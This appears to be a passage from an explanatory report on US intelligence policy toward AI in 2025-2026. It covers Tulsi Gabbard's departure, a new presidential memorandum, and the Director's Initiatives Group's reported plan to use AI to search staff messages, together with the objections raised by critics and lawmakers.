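PBS reported that Gabbard resigned on May 22, 2026, citing her husband's cancer diagnosis, with June 30 as her last day. Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting director, and then nominated Jay Clayton, the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Clayton took office on August 3, according to ODNI's *Leadership* page.

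It is unclear whether ODNI ever issued the AI framework, and a later White House memorandum may have made it outdated. NSPM-11, signed while Gabbard was serving out her notice, replaced the Biden-era memorandum that ICD 505 relies on for its risk rules and impact assessments. It did not cancel ICD 505 by name, but those parts of the directive now refer to a document no longer in force. The White House gave other officials, led by the government's committee on national security systems and its budget office, until September 3 to write a new policy on AI in such systems. The agencies then had to revise their own rules to match.

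The memorandum made a version of Gabbard's buying rule into presidential policy. Agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI, but may build their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. The memorandum also gave the DNI, the Secretary of War and the agency heads until October 3 to change their procurement so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accused it of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum does prohibit unlawful surveillance and hold agency heads accountable, but it leaves much of the detail to later policies and a classified annex.

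Meanwhile, Congress was trying to fill gaps at ODNI. Federal News Network reported that the House committee's intelligence bill would write the chief AI officer's post into law and "significantly" increase funding for access to the most advanced models. The Senate Intelligence Committee wanted that officer to review how agencies label AI-generated intelligence, and wanted the DNI to issue guidance on agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. But its bill would abolish the post of chief data officer, who sets the standards for documenting training data under ICD 505.

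Clayton has shown little public interest in continuing Gabbard's programme. He did not mention AI in his opening statement to the Senate, *Statement of Jay Clayton* (2026). In his answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026), he discussed AI only as something adversaries might use, but the committee had not asked him about the agencies' own tools. Asked to reverse one of Gabbard's other changes, he replied that he was "not privy to specific details" of what she had done to ODNI.

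He told senators that ODNI should be a lean body that coordinates and sets priorities, like a corporate board, MeriTalk reported. Gabbard's plan for central purchasing fits this model poorly, because a board can tell its divisions to buy AI from several suppliers but wouldn't normally pick their software.

Clayton's larger AI role is outside the agencies. On October 4, 2026, Trump put him in charge of the "Super Intelligence Force", a White House group named after the president's preferred term for AI. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Two weeks later, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group was focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. This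 is awkward for Clayton because the agencies he oversees are under orders to buy quickly from the same industry.

The agencies have been reorganising without waiting for ODNI. At the 2026 Amazon summit, a year after Gabbard appeared there, CIA Director John Ratcliffe set out his plans to speed up AI adoption, according to the Washington Examiner's *John Ratcliffe fast-tracks adoption of AI within CIA* (2026). Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, reported that the CIA had opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for companies and had already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. The office addresses the problem Gabbard wanted to solve with her unclassified rooms, but only for the CIA. The NSA planned to start setting up its own AI centre in October and have its new structure fully running by January 2027.

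## How lawmakers, former officials and technologists responded

Gabbard's remarks at the Amazon summit made headlines, but few people with relevant expertise responded to them, and no lawmaker seems to have done so. The strongest reactions came a month later, after The Washington Post reported that the Director's Initiatives Group (DIG) wanted to run AI on intelligence officers' emails and chats. Gabbard had praised this task force for using AI on the Kennedy files.

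### Replies to the summit remarks

Lauren Harper, the government secrecy specialist who had criticised the unredacted release of John F. Kennedy records in March, gave the clearest direct reply. In her newsletter, she agreed that declassification is far too slow. Reviewers often work line by line, and several agencies may each get to withhold part of a record. But she wrote that AI was "not a guarantee that agencies will ultimately agree to release the records", especially when no executive order covers them.

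This is a good objection, because software that shortens the reading still can't settle an argument between two agencies about whether a record is sensitive. The Kennedy files don't test this, because Trump had ordered their release. AI could make the problem worse, since a tool that learns from reviewers who withheld too much will also withhold too much, and will do it faster.

Harper suggested a different reform, modelled on Indexing on Demand, a programme at the National Archives' National Declassification Center that lets the public say which records to prioritise. Harper thought this would help stop the DNI from releasing only "politically convenient information".

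She had some grounds for that worry. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Politicizing declassification has dire consequences* described a Biden-era plan for countering domestic terrorism as the only document the DIG had declassified up to then. A legal group linked to Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff, had requested it. The DIG released more later, but the five releases featured on its web page, ODNI's *Director's Initiatives Group (DIG)*, all concern alleged misconduct under Obama or Biden. Some of those records may well deserve to be public, but faster review makes it more important who chooses what to review.

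No one comparable publicly defended Gabbard's specific claims. CIO Dive reported that national security leaders were "bullish" on AI for work such as declassification, which is different from vouching for her figures.

The closest thing to expert support came at a November 2025 panel on overclassification, though the speakers were not responding to Gabbard's summit remarks. Ezra Cohen, a former acting under secretary of defense for intelligence, said Gabbard had been "really good at representing the public interest" (Council on Foreign Relations, *Overcoming a Culture of Secrecy*, 2025). Cohen now works for Oracle, which sells cloud computing to the government, so he has a commercial interest in how agencies modernise.

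Cohen was much less happy with the government's work on AI for declassification. He said a dozen or so efforts were under way, duplicating each other so much that they were "extremely wasteful", and he wanted a single central programme. This resembles Gabbard's idea of buying one tool for all 18 agencies, but Cohen wanted the programme run from outside the intelligence community, because more classified information exists outside it than inside. He said Congress had already given this job to the federal chief information officer, and the Biden administration did nothing about it.

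Cohen also raised an obstacle that Gabbard hadn't mentioned at the summit. Officials decide what to classify by consulting written guides, and he guessed that the government has about a thousand of them, some of which conflict. A model trained on contradictory rules can't apply them consistently, however capable it is. Cohen wanted every agency to merge its guides into one, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has done, and then wanted those merged into a single guide for the whole government, though this would be slow and dull work.

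Michael Thomas, who directs the office that oversees the classification system, told the same audience that there will never be enough people to review all the government's digital records. He expected that officials would have to trust some machine assistance. But he asked "how do I oversee an algorithm?" and wondered whether he had the workforce to do it. If he doesn't, agencies such as ODNI will largely be checking their own tools.

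### The task force's other jobs

When Gabbard announced the DIG on April 8, 2025, ODNI put three of the group's jobs ahead of declassification: investigating "weaponization" (the administration's term for using government power against political opponents), rooting out politicised intelligence, and exposing leaks. The group was also supposed to find wasteful spending. ODNI listed eleven executive orders and a presidential memorandum as the basis for this work, and later claimed the group had "full enforcement capabilities".

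The DIG was therefore supposed to make the agencies' secrets public and investigate the people who worked there. Tools that search large amounts of text would be useful for both.

Government Executive (2025) reported that in February 2025, Gabbard said she had fired more than 100 officers from 15 agencies after a group of NSA employees used an official chat system to discuss sexual themes and gender transition surgery. The next month, ODNI announced a leak investigation focused on the top secret version of Intelink, the network that analysts and spies use to exchange classified material.

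Two days after Gabbard announced the DIG, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he suspected it of conducting a "witch hunt" for officers it considered disloyal to Trump. Reuters' *Top Democrat says new Gabbard task force is 'witch hunt'* (2025) noted that he cited no specific evidence. His suspicion was then based on little more than the group's stated aims and the administration's record.

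### The reported plan to search staff messages

In the Post article *Gabbard's Team Has Sought Spy Agency Data to Enforce Trump's Agenda* (July 8, 2025), Aaron Schaffer, Ellen Nakashima and Warren Strobel reported, citing unnamed sources, that the DIG had sought emails and chat logs from several intelligence agencies. The group reportedly planned to use AI to look for efforts to undermine the administration's agenda.

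Marcus's article for The Independent, *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails to find spies*, listed the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency among the agencies the group had approached. He also relayed that the effort had so far been unsuccessful. The allegation is that the DIG asked for the messages and planned to search them. There is no public evidence that it obtained them or ran an AI tool on them.

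ODNI's press secretary, Olivia Coleman, accused the Post of "spinning up falsehoods from anonymous sources who lack credibility" in a statement that Newsmax published in full. She said Gabbard's team was exposing the truth and ending the politicisation of intelligence. But she did not say which parts of the Post's report were false, or specifically deny that the DIG had asked for the messages or planned to search them with AI.

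On July 3, before the story appeared, Gabbard publicly called Nakashima "a clear political op" and accused her of using deceptive tactics to reach intelligence officials, which the Post called unfounded. The dispute is a reason to treat both accounts with care, though it doesn't make the reporting wrong.

The leaders of the House Intelligence Committee split along party lines. Jim Himes, its top Democrat, is one of the few members of Congress whose job includes knowing about groups like the DIG, but he said he had "limited visibility" into it. He added that what he had seen gave him "real cause for concern". Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, praised Gabbard's efforts to create accountability.

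### Objections to the plan

On July 22, Representatives Zoe Lofgren, Jamie Raskin and four other House Democrats asked the intelligence community's acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, to investigate. Their letter contains 13 questions (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025). They relied on the Post for the facts, so the letter does not independently confirm the plan.

Critics mainly feared political screening of career analysts, including people who had served under earlier administrations. They also doubted that the AI tools would work, which depends heavily on the purpose of the search. A search for the source of a particular leak can start from a known document and check who opened or forwarded it, but a search for "disloyalty" has no such starting point. An analyst who writes to a colleague that the president's claim about Venezuela is wrong might be undermining the president's agenda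 or doing the job properly, and a program can't reliably distinguish the two.

Even a search for leakers would flag many innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100,000 employees are leakers, and a tool catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 45 leakers and about 1,000 innocent people. Those people could lose their security clearances and careers, whereas a false alarm in declassification wastes a reviewer's time. Reason's *The Intelligence Community's AI Revolution*, a general article that doesn't discuss Gabbard, adds that people struggle to challenge an AI's inferences about them when nobody can trace how it reached them.

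The second objection was to putting so much sensitive material in one place. One of the Post's sources called the proposed collection a "treasure trove" for foreign intelligence services. Agencies divide secrets into compartments so that a single spy or careless employee can expose only a few of them. Staff messages cut across those compartments because they can reveal who works on what, with whom, and sometimes which sources are involved. The lawmakers asked what would stop an AI tool from combining data that the rules require agencies to keep apart.

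This danger comes from pooling the messages, which AI search doesn't strictly require. Each agency could run the search on its own systems and share only the results. That would do nothing to prevent political screening, but it would give a foreign intelligence service much less to steal.

The lawmakers' third concern was information about Americans who don't work for the agencies. They asked whether the DIG had queried data collected under Section 702, a surveillance law that lets the government gather foreigners' communications without individual warrants. This surveillance also picks up some messages to and from Americans. They also asked whether ODNI had carried out privacy and civil liberties reviews, which ICD 505 generally requires for AI systems.

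In one question, the lawmakers named a contractor, Mojave Research. The company's website highlights press coverage of its election security work for the intelligence community, including an investigation of voting systems in Puerto Rico. The lawmakers did not explain what they thought the company was doing for the DIG, and its election work doesn't show that it was involved in searching staff messages.

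The six signatories asked the inspector general for a briefing within 30 days and a written report later. All six belonged to the House minority, so they could not force an answer. It is unclear whether the inspector general replied.

### The administration's case

The administration could point to a real problem, since people with access to secrets had been giving them to reporters. ODNI cited leaks, including one to the Huffington Post, when it announced the Intelink investigation. Monitoring staff on classified networks was also not new. Agencies have run programmes to detect insider threats since Obama ordered them to in 2011, and officers can't expect much privacy on a top secret system.

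Gabbard also argued that the agencies were already political. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), her team believed "deep state" officials were shaping intelligence to suit their own preferences, while intelligence officials feared her team would do the same. If her team was right, analysts' messages to each other would be an obvious place to look for proof.

But Gabbard's own words made it hard to separate catching leakers from punishing opponents. When she announced criminal referrals, she wrote that "deep-state criminals" had leaked "for partisan political purposes to undermine POTUS' agenda", according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025). Disagreeing with the president's agenda is not a crime, though leaking classified information can be, whatever the motive.

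Gabbard's team also weakened its claim to be neutral by how it handled one assessment. The Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote that Joe Kent, then her chief of staff, had pushed analysts to redo work on Venezuela so it could not be "used against the DNI or POTUS". Anyone searching for politicised analysis has to judge what counts as political, and her office would have had trouble persuading analysts to trust its judgment.

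### Congress and the end of the group

Some Republicans also sought information about the DIG. In July 2025, the Republican-led Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) described a provision requiring the DNI to report to Congress on the group's personnel. In December, Congress required a classified report on the group in the annual defence law, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Gabbard's office missed the deadline.

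The missing report concerned basic information about who worked for the DIG. Members of Congress had tried and failed to find this out, according to *How Tulsi Gabbard's Secret Task Force Imploded*, an online newsletter account by theiceman.

On February 10, 2026, Gabbard told Reuters that she had wound down the DIG and moved its members elsewhere in ODNI, after two sources had described the decision to the news agency (*Exclusive-Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force*, 2026). She said the group was always meant to be temporary, according to the Associated Press' *Gabbard ends intelligence reform task force after less than a year*. Her April 2025 announcement of the group had not mentioned that.

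James Erdman, a senior CIA officer who served in the DIG, gave a different account to a Senate committee in May 2026. In written testimony that Senators Paul and Johnson (2026) forwarded to the CIA's director, he said the group ended partly because of a memo about the pipe bombs planted in Washington the night before the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol.

A journalist had told ODNI that the bomber was a CIA employee, and DIG members drafted a memo passing on the claim, which they could not check. Gabbard's deputy, Aaron Lukas, shared the draft with his CIA counterpart, and within hours it had reached senior officials at several agencies. FBI agents questioned the accused woman, who was innocent, and searched her home before a video established her alibi. In December, prosecutors charged someone else.

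The accusation relied on an analysis of the bomber's walk that supposedly produced an "up to 98 percent match". This analysis was separate from the AI search of staff messages that the Post had described, but that search would also have produced names with impressive-looking scores, and the DIG had already helped circulate one such name without verifying it.

Erdman said the memo helped cause a pause in December 2025 and the DIG's dissolution in January. Gabbard told officials that the information had spread without her knowledge while she was abroad, according to a CBS report relayed by theiceman. Erdman testified that the DIG had consulted ODNI's lawyers and senior leaders. Coleman declined to comment on the record about Erdman's account of the closure, Raw Story reported. Erdman is credible on this point, since he supported the DIG and had little reason to invent an embarrassing reason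 for its closure. Gabbard may also have planned the group as temporary and then closed it sooner than she intended.

The wider dispute continued after the DIG closed. In February 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat and former CIA analyst, objected to reports that intelligence staff were taking part in other "weaponization groups". Slotkin (2026) wrote that this suggested a willingness to use them against Trump's "perceived political enemies". Her complaint concerned people and resources rather than AI.

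Erdman, who defended the DIG, alleged that the CIA had illegally monitored its members' computers and phones, including their contact with whistleblowers. The claim remains unproven. The CIA's spokeswoman disputed that he was appearing as a whistleblower. ODNI said it was investigating, according to NTD's *ODNI Says It’s Investigating Allegations CIA Spied on Gabbard Task Force*, and the Republican senator Grassley (2026) asked the inspector general to review the allegation.

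Erdman also testified that, after the DIG closed, the CIA took back 40 boxes of John F. Kennedy assassination files that were being processed for declassification. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Tulsi Gabbard’s office denies Florida lawmaker’s claim of CIA raid* (2026) reported that Representative Anna Paulina Luna described a CIA raid on Gabbard's office and that Coleman denied there had been one. Erdman's account could be true without a raid. If he is right about the boxes, they illustrate Harper's point, because no AI tool can speed up the release of files that an agency has taken back.
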